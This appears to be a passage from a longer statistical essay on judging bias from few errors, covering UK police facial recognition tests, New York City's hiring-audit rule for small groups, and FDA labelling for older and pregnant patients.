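The Met and South Wales Police had the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, test their software, NEC's NeoFace. Over five days in the summer of 2022, 405 volunteers, mostly extras from acting agencies, along with some police cadets, walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about 4,000 times in total (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). The laboratory later replayed the footage against a watchlist of 178,000 custody photographs, with about equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

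An estimated 132,000 members of the public also walked past, but the laboratory disregarded their matches because it could not tell which were correct. Its findings about bias therefore come only from the volunteers. The laboratory also left people of mixed and other ethnicities out of the comparison, to have more volunteers in the three largest groups.

The watchlist was about 20 times as long as any the police had used, because Mansfield wanted enough false matches to compare groups. Mansfield then scaled the rates down for shorter watchlists. At a threshold of 0.60, the software's default, up to 0.30% of passes produced a false match. With a watchlist of 10,000, the rate would be about one-eighteenth of that, or 1 in 6,000.

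| Match threshold | False matches | People falsely matched | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.60, adjusted face detection | 12 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | about 19 | 15 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | about 46 | 33 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| *Share of passes* | | | *26%* | *29%* | *45%* |

At settings of 0.58 and 0.56, Mansfield found that the system falsely matched more Black volunteers than Asian or white ones, a statistically significant imbalance. The imbalance was not significant at 0.60 and 0.62, and at 0.64 there were no false matches to compare. Mansfield concluded that the system was "equitable" at 0.60 and above, and recommended that the police use those settings where they could.

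The conclusion follows partly from how Mansfield defined "equitable". A system counted as equitable if results did not differ between groups, if the difference was not statistically significant, or if it made no practical difference. Under the second condition, a test that fails to detect a disparity counts as showing that the system is equitable. The first condition was met at a threshold of 0.64, where there were no false matches and the rate was therefore "identically 0.0 for all demographic groups". But only 111 of the volunteers were Black. Zero false matches among 111 people is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a false match rate of up to 2.7% for Black people under the same conditions.

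### Fussey's objection

In August 2025, shortly before the Met used the cameras at the Notting Hill Carnival, Pete Fussey, a professor at the University of Essex who had reviewed the force's earlier trials, said the laboratory's results did not support its claims about the absence of bias. According to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*, Fussey objected that the Met was drawing decisive conclusions from "just seven false matches", although its system had analysed millions of faces. (Strictly, there were seven people and twelve false matches.)

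The police replied that the technology was "reliable and effective", that it had led to more than 1,000 arrests since the start of 2024, and that only one in more than 33,000 potential matches that year had been wrong. Their reply did not compare groups, so it did not answer the objection.

Fussey was right that seven people are too few to rule out a serious disparity. If Black people were twice as likely as everyone else to be falsely matched, a one-sided test on seven falsely matched people would detect the disparity only about 15% of the time. If they were three times as likely, the test would detect it about a third of the time.

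But the seven are still informative, and the verdict of "not significant" is questionable. None of them was white, although white volunteers made 45% of the passes. If risk had been equal, the chance of that would have been 0.55^7, or 1.5%. An exact test comparing all three ethnic groups gives a P value of about 1.7%. The imbalance by age is more striking. All seven were between 21 and 30, and the chance that seven people would all fall in the same age group, out of four, is about 1 in 4,000.

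Mansfield does not name the test behind the conclusion about false matches. In later studies, the laboratory compared groups' average rates using t-tests and analysis of variance. Those methods can miss a disparity when errors are rare, because one person who triggers several false matches increases the spread of the results. The choice of test may therefore explain the difference. The laboratory also made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so a P value of 1.7% for ethnicity is only moderate evidence by itself. The result for age would remain significant after a correction for 100 comparisons.

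Mansfield is more candid in the discussion than in the verdict, warning that if the settings allow more false alerts, these will probably fall disproportionately on Black and Asian people. Mansfield also uses still photographs to estimate false match rates for a watchlist of 10,000 with the same ethnic mix as the Met's arrests. At a threshold of 0.60, the estimated rate was about 1 in 4,300 for Black men, 1 in 4,700 for Black women and 1 in 4,600 for Asian men. It was below 1 in 10,000 for Asian women and for white men and women.

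The public summaries left out most of this. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), on the police science website Science & Technology in Policing, reported settings with "no statistical significance between demographic performance". The trade publication ID Tech Wire wrote that there was no statistically significant difference at the Met's settings and added, "in other words, bias was eliminated from the system."

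### Eight of ten false alerts

On October 31, 2025, the Met published a report on its use of the cameras. Between September 2024 and September 2025, it scanned more than three million faces and arrested 962 people. Ten people set off false alerts. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each.

Eight of the ten people falsely matched were Black. The Metropolitan Police said this was "based on a very small sample size" and that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant", according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force's press release, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, omits this figure and cites independent testing as showing that the system "performs consistently across different demographic groups". Neither account names the statistical test the force used.

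Whether eight out of ten is significant depends on how many of the people scanned were Black. If everyone faced the same risk and a share *s* of those scanned were Black, the chance of eight or more Black people among ten false alerts would be

45*s*^8(1 − *s*)^2 + 10*s*^9(1 − *s*) + *s*^10

| Black share of people scanned | Chance of eight or more out of ten | Estimated risk for Black people compared with others |
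|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 4 in a million | 26 times |
| 40% | 1.2% | 6 times |
| 50% | 5.5% | 4 times |

The first row uses the Black share of London's population in the 2021 census. The share in the crowds scanned may be very different, since the Met chooses where to put the cameras and used them at the Carnival, which celebrates Afro-Caribbean culture. But the result would miss significance in this one-sided test only if about 49% or more of the people scanned over the whole year were Black. Even at 50%, the result would be inconclusive rather than reassuring, because the 95% interval for the risk to Black people would run from 0.8 to 39 times the risk to others.

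Ten false matches are therefore enough to reveal a large racial disparity, provided the evaluator knows the racial makeup of the people scanned. The Met blamed the small sample, but the missing information is that makeup. Its absence also weakens the case against the police. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, called it "disturbing" that 80% of the people wrongly flagged were Black, but that percentage cannot show a disparity until it is compared with the share of Black people among those scanned.

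Even with that comparison, a disparity would not prove that the software was at fault. People are more likely to set off a false alert if the watchlist contains many faces resembling theirs, so software that treated every group alike could produce the same pattern if a large share of the people on the watchlist were Black. The people stopped would be just as affected, but the remedy would differ. Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, has asked the Met to publish its assessments of watchlists and locations, and accuses it of withholding data, according to the London Assembly's *Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause*.

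The Met deletes the biometric data of people who do not trigger an alert, so it cannot look up their ethnicity afterwards, but it could still estimate the ethnic mix of the crowd. In the 2022 test, staff estimated the crowd's size by counting people in one minute of every half-hour of video, and observers could record apparent ethnicity in the same way. Such judgments are often wrong for individuals, but they only need to be accurate enough to show whether the Black share was closer to 15% or 50%.

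The police could have made a good argument that the false alert rate for Black people was well within national guidance, which suggests that false alerts should be rarer than 1 in 1,000 in most deployments. Suppose only 5% of the three million people scanned were Black, the least favourable plausible assumption for this argument. Eight false alerts among those 150,000 people would be a rate of about 1 in 19,000, with an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000. The data do not show how much higher the rate was for Black people than for everyone else.

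### What more errors revealed in another system

The Police National Database holds custody photographs from across Britain, and officers search it to identify unknown faces from sources such as security cameras. It uses Cognitec's software rather than NeoFace, so its test results do not show how NeoFace behaves, but they illustrate what can be learned from the same group of volunteers when a test produces more errors.

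The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports 3,914 searches with photographs of the 2022 volunteers, none of whom was in the reference set for those searches. At a threshold of 0.8, about 2.7% of the searches (roughly 100) returned someone else's photograph. The NeoFace test produced twelve false matches at 0.60.

The rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The difference between white people and the other two groups had a P value below 0.1%. The figure for Black people combined very different rates for women (9.9%) and men (0.4%).

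At a threshold of 0.85, the rates fell to 0.6%, 0.2% and zero. The order of the groups was the same, but the laboratory considered the differences too small to be statistically significant. At 0.9 there were no false matches. A higher threshold protects people in every group, but it also removes the errors that an evaluator needs to measure a disparity.

A false match in the database can make someone a potential suspect, although officers must check each match by eye. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias but reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%.

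Britain's data protection regulator demanded "urgent clarity" about bias in police facial recognition from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that the ministry said it had bought a replacement algorithm with no statistically significant bias. Without the number of errors in the test behind this claim, the public cannot tell whether the new software is fairer or the test produced too few errors to show a difference.

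### Essex reaches a conclusion from six people

In 2026, University of Cambridge researchers drew a conclusion from even fewer errors than the Met had. Essex Police had commissioned them to test its live system, which uses Corsight software, and they had 188 actors walk past the cameras. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that the system misidentified six people. Four were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the sample, and the researchers considered this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If everyone had faced the same risk of being misidentified, the chance that at least four of the six would be Black is 3.8%. That is modest evidence, but the researchers could calculate this probability because they knew who had walked past.

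The main finding was that the system was significantly more likely to correctly recognise Black people on the watchlist than people from other ethnic groups, so a wanted person was more likely to be caught if they were Black. Essex Police paused its use of the cameras.

A separate study, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), ran the software on the footage from 2022. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, which some forces have used, the software produced seven false alerts for three people, two of them Black and one Asian. The laboratory wrote that the number was too small for the variation to be statistically significant, but still listed the system as equitable at that setting. At a threshold of 50, it produced 21 false alerts for ten people. The difference between groups became significant, and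 the laboratory judged the system not equitable with a watchlist of 18,000.

This time the laboratory also referred to the guidance of 1 in 1,000, which could serve as a tolerance. At a threshold of 55 and with the same watchlist, the expected false alert rate for Black women is about 1 in 1,200, just inside the limit. But the estimate comes from a single woman, whom the software wrongly matched on about half of her walks, and its standard error is as large as the estimate. The true rate could easily be above 1 in 1,000, so the result for Black women was inconclusive against that tolerance.

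Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026), published in May, reported that the laboratory had found the algorithm "equitable with no statistically significant bias identified". The force said it had revised its procedures, and it resumed using the cameras. It reported no false matches in 22 deployments and 353,000 attempted matches, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

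If each attempted match is counted as one person scanned, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the overall false match rate at about 1 in 118,000. For a group that made up 3% of those scanned, the bound would be about 1 in 3,500. Both bounds are far below the tolerance, so the record is good evidence that false matches are rare in every group of that size, but not that they are equally rare across groups.

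### The 2026 court ruling and the spread of cameras

Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom the Met's system misidentified in 2024, challenged the force in court with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. The High Court rejected their case in April 2026. It wrote that the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted", as quoted in Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*.

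The judges had to decide whether the Met's policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with people's rights, according to *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026), so their ruling is not a finding that the system is unbiased. Page adds that the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered. The claimants planned to appeal, according to *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026).

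The police are scanning more people. In January 2026 the home secretary announced that the number of camera vans in England and Wales would rise fivefold, to 50. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the Met also plans to mount cameras on street furniture such as lampposts in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed such cameras and the police made 173 arrests.

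More scanning may not produce enough errors to show whether the system is biased. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that a trial by London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces, cost £320,000 and produced a single false match. If a group makes up 10% of the people scanned, a single false match has a 10% chance of falling on one of its members even when everyone runs the same risk. No test at the 5% level could therefore have found a disparity against that group, however large.

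## New York City's rule for small groups in hiring audits

In the police tests, evaluators decided for themselves how to report groups with too few errors. New York City's regulation of automated hiring includes a written rule for small groups. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using software that scores or screens job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites and tell applicants about the software.

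Under this law, an employer may keep using a tool that does badly in its audit. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, tells employers that the law does not require any specific action based on audit results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### How an audit divides applicants

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. If 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, their selection rate is 40%. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. For tools that produce scores, the auditor instead uses the scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants.

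Federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. New York City sets no minimum ratio, but a ratio below 0.8 could still be used against an employer in court.

Auditors must calculate impact ratios by sex, by seven categories of race and ethnicity, and by the 14 combinations of the two. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example with about 2,600 applicants, of whom 24 are Native American or Alaska Native men and 17 are women of the same group. The tool selects seven of these women, or 41.2%, compared with 52.2% of white men, the most selected group. The women's impact ratio is 0.789, the only one of the 14 below 0.8.

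If the tool had selected one more of these women, their ratio would have been 0.90. The 95% interval for the published ratio, calculated with the formula used earlier for the laboratory trial, is 0.44 to 1.40, so the result is inconclusive. DCWP's example gives only the ratio.

### What the rule allows

New York City added its rule for small groups in April 2023, after two rounds of public comments. When calculating impact ratios, an auditor may leave out "a category that represents less than 2% of the data" used for the audit. The published summary must then include the auditor's justification, the number of applicants in the category and the category's selection or scoring rate. *The Rules of the City of New York* still contained this wording in November 2025 and listed no amendment since the rule took effect in May 2023. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study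 of how tools like those audited affect employees.

In DCWP's example, an auditor could leave out three of the 14 combinations: Native American men, Native American women and Pacific Islander women. That would remove the only ratio below 0.8. But readers could still work out that ratio from the number of women in the group and their selection rate, so an auditor who follows the rule fully hides much less than one who omits the group altogether.

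*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that the city adopted the rule because of concerns that low statistical power would distort results. Holistic AI, a company that audits hiring tools, traces the threshold to the 1978 federal Uniform Guidelines on employee selection, which ask employers to check for discrimination against groups that make up at least 2% of the local labor force or of the relevant workforce. The federal threshold determines which groups an employer must check, not whether there is enough data about them.

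### Why a percentage is the wrong measure

As with the thirty prompts in one language, precision depends on the size of the group, not on its share of the total. Suppose a tool selects 36% of a small group and 50% of the most selected group, which makes up half of all applicants. The small group's impact ratio is 0.72 whatever the size of the audit, but that ratio is much less certain in a small audit than in a large one.

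| | Audit of 1,000 applicants | Audit of 100,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the small group | 25 | 1,900 |
| Share of applicants | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| May the auditor omit the impact ratio? | No | Yes |
| Number selected | 9 | 684 |
| Selection rate, with 95% interval | 36% (18% to 57%) | 36% (34% to 38%) |
| Impact ratio, with 95% interval | 0.72 (0.42 to 1.22) | 0.72 (0.68 to 0.76) |

In the larger audit, the whole interval is below 0.8, which is strong evidence of a disparity, but the auditor may leave the group out of the ratios. In the smaller audit, the auditor must publish the group's ratio, even though it is compatible with the tool selecting the group at less than half the rate of the most selected group or at a higher rate than that group.

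The number of people needed also depends on the share of applicants the tool selects. Suppose it selects half of a small group and half of a very large comparison group. The small group then needs about 125 people for an 80% chance of ruling out a ratio of 0.8 or lower, using a one-sided 95% bound. If the tool selects 10% of each group, the small group needs about 1,100 people. The 2% rule allows an auditor to omit a group of 125 from any audit of more than 6,250 people, whatever the selection rate.

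DCWP's second example shows the opposite problem, in which one applicant in a very small group can change the results for every other group. The example has only 168 applicants, so even a group of four makes up 2.4% of the data and must have an impact ratio. Three of the four Pacific Islander men score above the median, which gives them a scoring rate of 75%, tied for the highest. If the fourth had also scored above the median, their rate would have been 100% and the ratios of the other 13 groups would have fallen by about a quarter, leaving all of them below 0.8, including Hispanic men, who started at 1.00.

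### What readers of published audits see

Audit reports can be hard to find. In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or might have chosen not to publish the results. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether the employer is complying.

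The reports they found contained 386 impact ratios, nine of them below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, audit firms' staff had said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. Some firms' clients had also paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published audits may therefore be unusually favorable.

Employers omitted information for 20% of impact ratios because the group made up less than 2% of the data. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) found the same pattern in a larger collection of 116 audits published by early November 2024, where the exclusions often removed the ratios for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders and for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

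Leaving out a small group can also change the other groups' ratios. One audit that Gerchick and colleagues examined appeared to choose its comparison group only from groups above 2%. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of the next most selected group and 42% of a third. The third group's ratio is 0.70 if the auditor compares it with the small group and 0.84 if the auditor compares it with the second. It is sensible to ignore the small group's rate when it is based on four people, but when it is based on 1,900, ignoring it could hide a real disparity affecting a much larger group.

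Missing data adds to the uncertainty, since 83% of the 116 audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results by assuming that all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group, and that the tool had selected either none or all of them. In DCWP's first example, which has 250 unidentified applicants, the selection rate for Native American women could be anywhere from 3% to 96% under these assumptions.

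Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extreme case. If the unidentified applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, only about two of them would be Native American women, and the range would narrow to between 37% and 47%. In the published audits, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption, compared with 28% if the unidentified applicants had the same mix as the others.

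The city also lets employers use an audit that pools data from several employers, or one based on test data if there is too little real data for a "statistically significant bias audit". The rules do not define this phrase or give a minimum number of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of audit reports used test data. Some auditors used randomly generated scores, which can fill every row of a table without showing how the tool treats real applicants. In one test, every group had the same selection rate.

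### The state comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called DCWP's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

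DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting, performs these bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But a complaint system that misroutes most callers would produce few complaints even if violations were common. The 32 companies were also a poor sample for judging compliance, because researchers had identified them from audits the companies had already published.

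DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Enforcement may nevertheless become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reported that DCWP had a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making was among its priorities. Stricter enforcement could make more employers publish audits, but auditors could still omit the ratio for a group of 1,900.

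### A standard based on precision

The National Center for Health Statistics, a US government agency that runs large health surveys, decides whether to publish a percentage based on how precise it is. Under its 2017 standard, the agency withholds a percentage if either the number of people or the effective sample size is below 30. The effective sample size is the number of people divided by the design effect described earlier.

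The agency then checks the 95% confidence interval. It withholds the percentage if the interval is at least 30 percentage points wide and generally publishes it if the interval is no more than 5 points wide. Between those limits, it withholds the percentage if the interval's width is more than 1.3 times the percentage. A statistician reviews some cases, such as a survey that finds no one with a condition. When the agency withholds a figure, it usually prints an asterisk in the table and a note that the estimate is unreliable.

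This standard gives the opposite result to New York's for the two groups in the table. The agency would withhold the selection rate for the group of 25 and publish the rate for the group of 1,900, whose interval is about 4 points wide.

The federal standard applies to single percentages and not to comparisons, so a hiring audit would need a separate test for the impact ratio. In DCWP's first example, the tool selects 37 of 87 Pacific Islander men. Their selection rate is precise enough to publish under the standard, but their impact ratio of 0.815 has an interval from 0.63 to 1.06, which is too wide to show whether the true ratio is above or below the minimum of 0.8. New York's requirement to publish the number of applicants and the selection rate is also worth keeping, because readers can use these figures to calculate the uncertainty or combine several audits.

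### The case for leaving small groups out

Privacy is one argument for excluding small groups, but the 2% rule does little to protect it, because the employer must still publish an excluded group's number of applicants and selection rate. If two Pacific Islander women apply and the audit reports a selection rate of 0%, anyone who knows that one of them applied learns that the tool rejected her. A rule meant to protect privacy would need to set a minimum number of people, and could let auditors combine several years of data until a group reached it.

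False alarms are a better argument for letting auditors omit ratios based on very few people. If a tool selects half of all applicants regardless of group, a group of 25 has an 11% chance of falling below four-fifths of that rate, while the chance for a group of 1,900 is practically zero. An employer that publishes a low ratio may be sued over what was only bad luck, so it has a reason not to publish the audit at all. Omitting these ratios may therefore persuade some employers to publish the rest. Publishing the interval with the ratio would also help, though a critic could still quote the ratio without it.

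But this argument justifies a minimum number of people, not a minimum percentage. With a minimum number, a small group eventually qualifies as employers collect or pool more data, but a group that makes up 1.5% of applicants every year never reaches 2%, even after tens of thousands of its members have applied. The excluded groups are mostly Indigenous, so the same groups' ratios are likely to be missing every year.

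## Drug labels that say too few patients were studied

New York lets auditors leave small groups out of the comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale, instead requires companies to state on a drug's label when a group was too small. The label here is the long document of evidence and instructions for doctors. Until the late 1990s, most labels had little or no information about older patients. FDA's *Specific Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drugs* (1997) added a label section on people aged 65 and over.

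### Different sentences for different amounts of evidence

If a drug's trials had too few older patients, the company must state on the label that the trials "did not include sufficient numbers of subjects aged 65 and over" to show whether older people respond differently from younger people. It must normally add that doctors should choose doses for older patients cautiously, usually starting low, because older people more often have weak kidneys, livers or hearts.

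If the trials had enough older patients and found no differences, the prescribed text begins "No overall differences in safety or effectiveness were observed" and ends with a warning that some older people may be more sensitive to the drug. If the trials found a difference, the company must describe it.

According to the FDA's *Geriatric Information in Human Prescription Drug and Biological Product Labeling* (2020), a draft guide for companies, a label can use the "no overall differences" sentence only if the trials had enough older patients to be likely to detect a difference. A company whose trials were too small has to use the sentence saying that too few older patients were studied. The definition of "equitable" in the London face recognition test had no such requirement for statistical power.

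The guide does not specify how large a difference the trials must be able to detect, or with what probability. It lists relevant factors, such as the number of patients and how much their results vary, and suggests that companies ask the agency if they are unsure. A doctor who reads that no overall differences were observed therefore cannot tell whether the trials would have detected a 50% increase in side effects or only a tripling. FDA has specified a figure of this kind for the heart risks of diabetes drugs.

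The rule also requires a company whose trials had enough older patients to give the number or percentage aged 65 and over, and the same for those aged 75 and over. If there were too few, FDA only recommends giving the count, although the count matters more in that case.

### The snapshot of a bowel drug

FDA also publishes web pages for the public called Drug Trials Snapshots. It has produced one for every novel drug since January 2015, according to its *Drug Trials Snapshots Summary Report (2015 and 2016)*. Each shows who took part in the main trials and whether benefits and side effects differed by sex, race or age.

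A typical example from FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots* covers Velsipity, a Pfizer pill for ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory disease of the bowel. FDA approved it in October 2023 on the strength of two trials with 741 patients, of whom 44 were 65 or older and 13 were Black. A third trial added information about safety. The results for older people look like this:

| Outcome | 65 and over, drug | 65 and over, placebo | Under 65, drug | Under 65, placebo |
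|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any adverse event, 52-week trial | 12 of 17 | 3 of 10 | 71% | 58% |
| Any adverse event, two 12-week trials | 6 of 13 | 6 of 11 | 49% | 47% |
| Remission at week 12, 52-week trial | 2 of 17 | 0 of 10 | 28% | 8% |
| Remission at week 52, same trial | 10 of 17 | 0 of 10 | 31% | 7% |
| Remission at week 12, second trial | 2 of 11 | 0 of 6 | 27% | 16% |

An adverse event is any medical problem during the trial, whether or not the drug caused it. In the 52-week trial, older people were 2.4 times as likely to have one on the drug as on the placebo, an inactive pill, but the 95% interval runs from 0.87 to 6.4. For younger people the ratio was 1.2. Older people taking the drug had adverse events about as often as younger people taking it. The ratio for older people is high only because few of the ten on the placebo had any.

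In the two shorter trials, the ratio for older people was 0.85, so they did slightly better on the drug. Combining all three trials gives 1.26, with an interval from 0.68 to 2.35. The data are compatible with the drug more than doubling older people's risk of an adverse event, or with it making no difference. FDA correctly wrote that the number of older patients was small and that any difference in side effects "could not be determined".

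The difference between 12 of 17 and 3 of 10 has a P value of about 5.7%, so a company could have made the more reassuring statement that there was "no significant increase in adverse events among older patients" without stating anything false.

Pfizer's drug label *Use in Specific Populations* includes the required statement that too few older patients were studied. It reports that 30 of the 577 people who took the drug were 65 or older, and only three of those were 75 or older. A serious side effect that none of the 30 had could still affect up to 9.5% of patients 65 and over, the same upper bound as for thirty test prompts with no failures. For patients 75 and over, the upper bound is 63%.

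Some of the snapshot's other figures show why a written verdict is useful for very small groups. In the second trial, three of five American Indian or Alaska Native patients on the drug went into remission, and the only one on the placebo did not. The table gives the benefit as 60 percentage points, with an interval from 17 to 103. A benefit of more than 100 points is impossible, and the interval includes it because the usual formula fails in groups this small. The lower end is above zero, so a reader who skipped the text and trusted the interval would conclude, as FDA rightly did not, that the drug works in this group, even though only one patient in the comparison took the placebo.

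### Aspirin and the star signs

Reporting many subgroups can also lead to the opposite error, a false alarm. The best-known example comes from ISIS-2, a trial of about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, published in 1988. Over five weeks, 9.4% of those given aspirin died of vascular causes, compared with 11.8% of those given a placebo. To show how misleading subgroups can be, the investigators divided the patients by star sign. Among Geminis and Libras, 11.1% died with aspirin and 10.2% without it, so aspirin seemed useless or slightly harmful. Among everyone else, it cut deaths from 12.1% to 9.0%.

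Statisticians usually advise testing whether the effect differs between groups, instead of testing each group separately and comparing the results, but that would not have been enough here. Among the Geminis and Libras, about 150 patients died with aspirin and about as many died without it. Comparing their result directly with everyone else's gives a P value of about 0.2%, which would seem convincing on its own. But there are 66 ways to choose two star signs out of twelve, and a Bonferroni correction for 66 comparisons raises the P value to about 12%.

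Readers can make that correction only if they know how many comparisons the researchers tried. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, set out a 30-item checklist, endorsed by many medical journals, for reports of randomised trials. Under it, researchers should report every subgroup analysis they performed and say which ones they planned in advance. When they discuss the trial's limitations, they should include imprecision and, where relevant, the number of analyses.

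Hopewell and colleagues point out that CONSORT guides reporting and does not prescribe methods. A researcher who planned an analysis by star sign in advance and reported it fully would therefore satisfy the items on subgroups. Readers still have to ask whether any difference between subgroups has a plausible cause and whether another trial found it too.

Velsipity's results for men and women show the value of a second trial. At week 12 of the first trial, the drug raised the remission rate by 31 percentage points among women and 11 among men. The P value for that gap is about 0.4%, so someone who saw only this trial might have concluded that the drug works much better in women. In the second trial, the gain was 6 points for women and 14 for men.

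FDA described the effect as "similar for males and females", which is a stronger claim than the data support. Averaging the two trials, with more weight on the more precise results, gives a gain of about 23 points for women and 12 for men. The interval for the difference runs from about zero to 22 points, so the drug may work equally well in both sexes or far better in women. FDA was careful with the groups that were obviously small, but 323 women and 418 men were also too few to show that the benefits were similar.

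### How pregnancy letters hid missing data

For pregnant women, companies often have no human data at all. From 1979, FDA required companies to summarise what they knew about pregnancy with one of five letters. FDA's *Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2008), a proposal to abolish the letters, gives the definitions:

| Category | Evidence |
|---|---|
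| A | Studies in pregnant women found no risk to the fetus |
| B | Animal studies found no harm, and there were no adequate studies in women; or animal studies found harm, but studies in women did not |
| C | Animal studies found harm, and there were no adequate studies in women; or there were no studies in animals or women |
| D | There was evidence of harm to human fetuses, but the benefits might justify the risk |
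| X | There was evidence of harm in animals or humans, and the risk clearly outweighed any benefit |

Category C covered both drugs with signs of harm and drugs that nobody had tested. A drug could stay in category C even after its first animal study found that it deformed fetuses. More than 60% of all products with a letter were in this category, so for most of them a doctor could not tell from the letter whether the drug had shown signs of harm or had not been tested.

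The alphabetical order made this worse. Participants at a 1997 public hearing told FDA that the letters gave the false impression that risk rose steadily from A to X. Categories C, D and X also depended partly on the drug's benefits, so two drugs equally dangerous to a fetus could have different letters if only one of them treated a serious disease.

In focus groups in 1999, obstetricians and family doctors told FDA that they used the letters as a guide to prescribing. In 2009, a research firm working for FDA interviewed 54 health care providers and found that many relied on the letter and almost nothing else on the label, according to FDA's *Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2014). They often took the letter from another source without looking at the label.

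### Text in place of letters

The 2014 rule abolished the letters. Companies must now describe the risks in words, beginning with human data, then animal data, then what the drug's mechanism suggests. They must state when there are no human data, and when the human data do not establish whether the drug causes harm. An advisory committee had urged FDA to distinguish "no data" from "limited data". Companies must also give the usual rates of birth defects and miscarriage, so that doctors can compare a drug's risk with them.

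FDA first planned to replace the letters with standard phrases, such as a low, moderate or high likelihood of increased risk. It dropped the phrases because they had the same limitations as the letters, according to FDA's *Questions and Answers Pregnancy and Lactation Labeling Rule*. A "moderate" rating, like a C, could have come from worrying results or from very few results. The prescribed sentence for older patients avoids this problem because it describes only the amount of evidence, not the risk.

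Pfizer's label for Velsipity separates the animal evidence from the human evidence. It warns that the drug may harm a fetus, because it caused deaths and malformations in rats and rabbits at five to six times the human exposure. It describes the data from human pregnancies as "insufficient to identify a drug-associated risk". Under the old system, the drug would probably have been in category C along with untested drugs.

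The text does not give the number of pregnancies, though, so a doctor cannot tell how insufficient the data are. Major birth defects occur in 2% to 4% of US pregnancies. If the usual rate is 3%, a study would need about 260 pregnancies to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Both five and 200 pregnancies would be too few for that, but 200 without a birth defect would be much more reassuring than five.

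### Whether doctors understand the new text better

When it issued the rule, FDA had no information about how better labels would affect doctors' decisions or patients' health. It estimated that the rule would cost $67 million to $78 million over ten years, depending on how it discounted future spending, and did not quantify the benefits.

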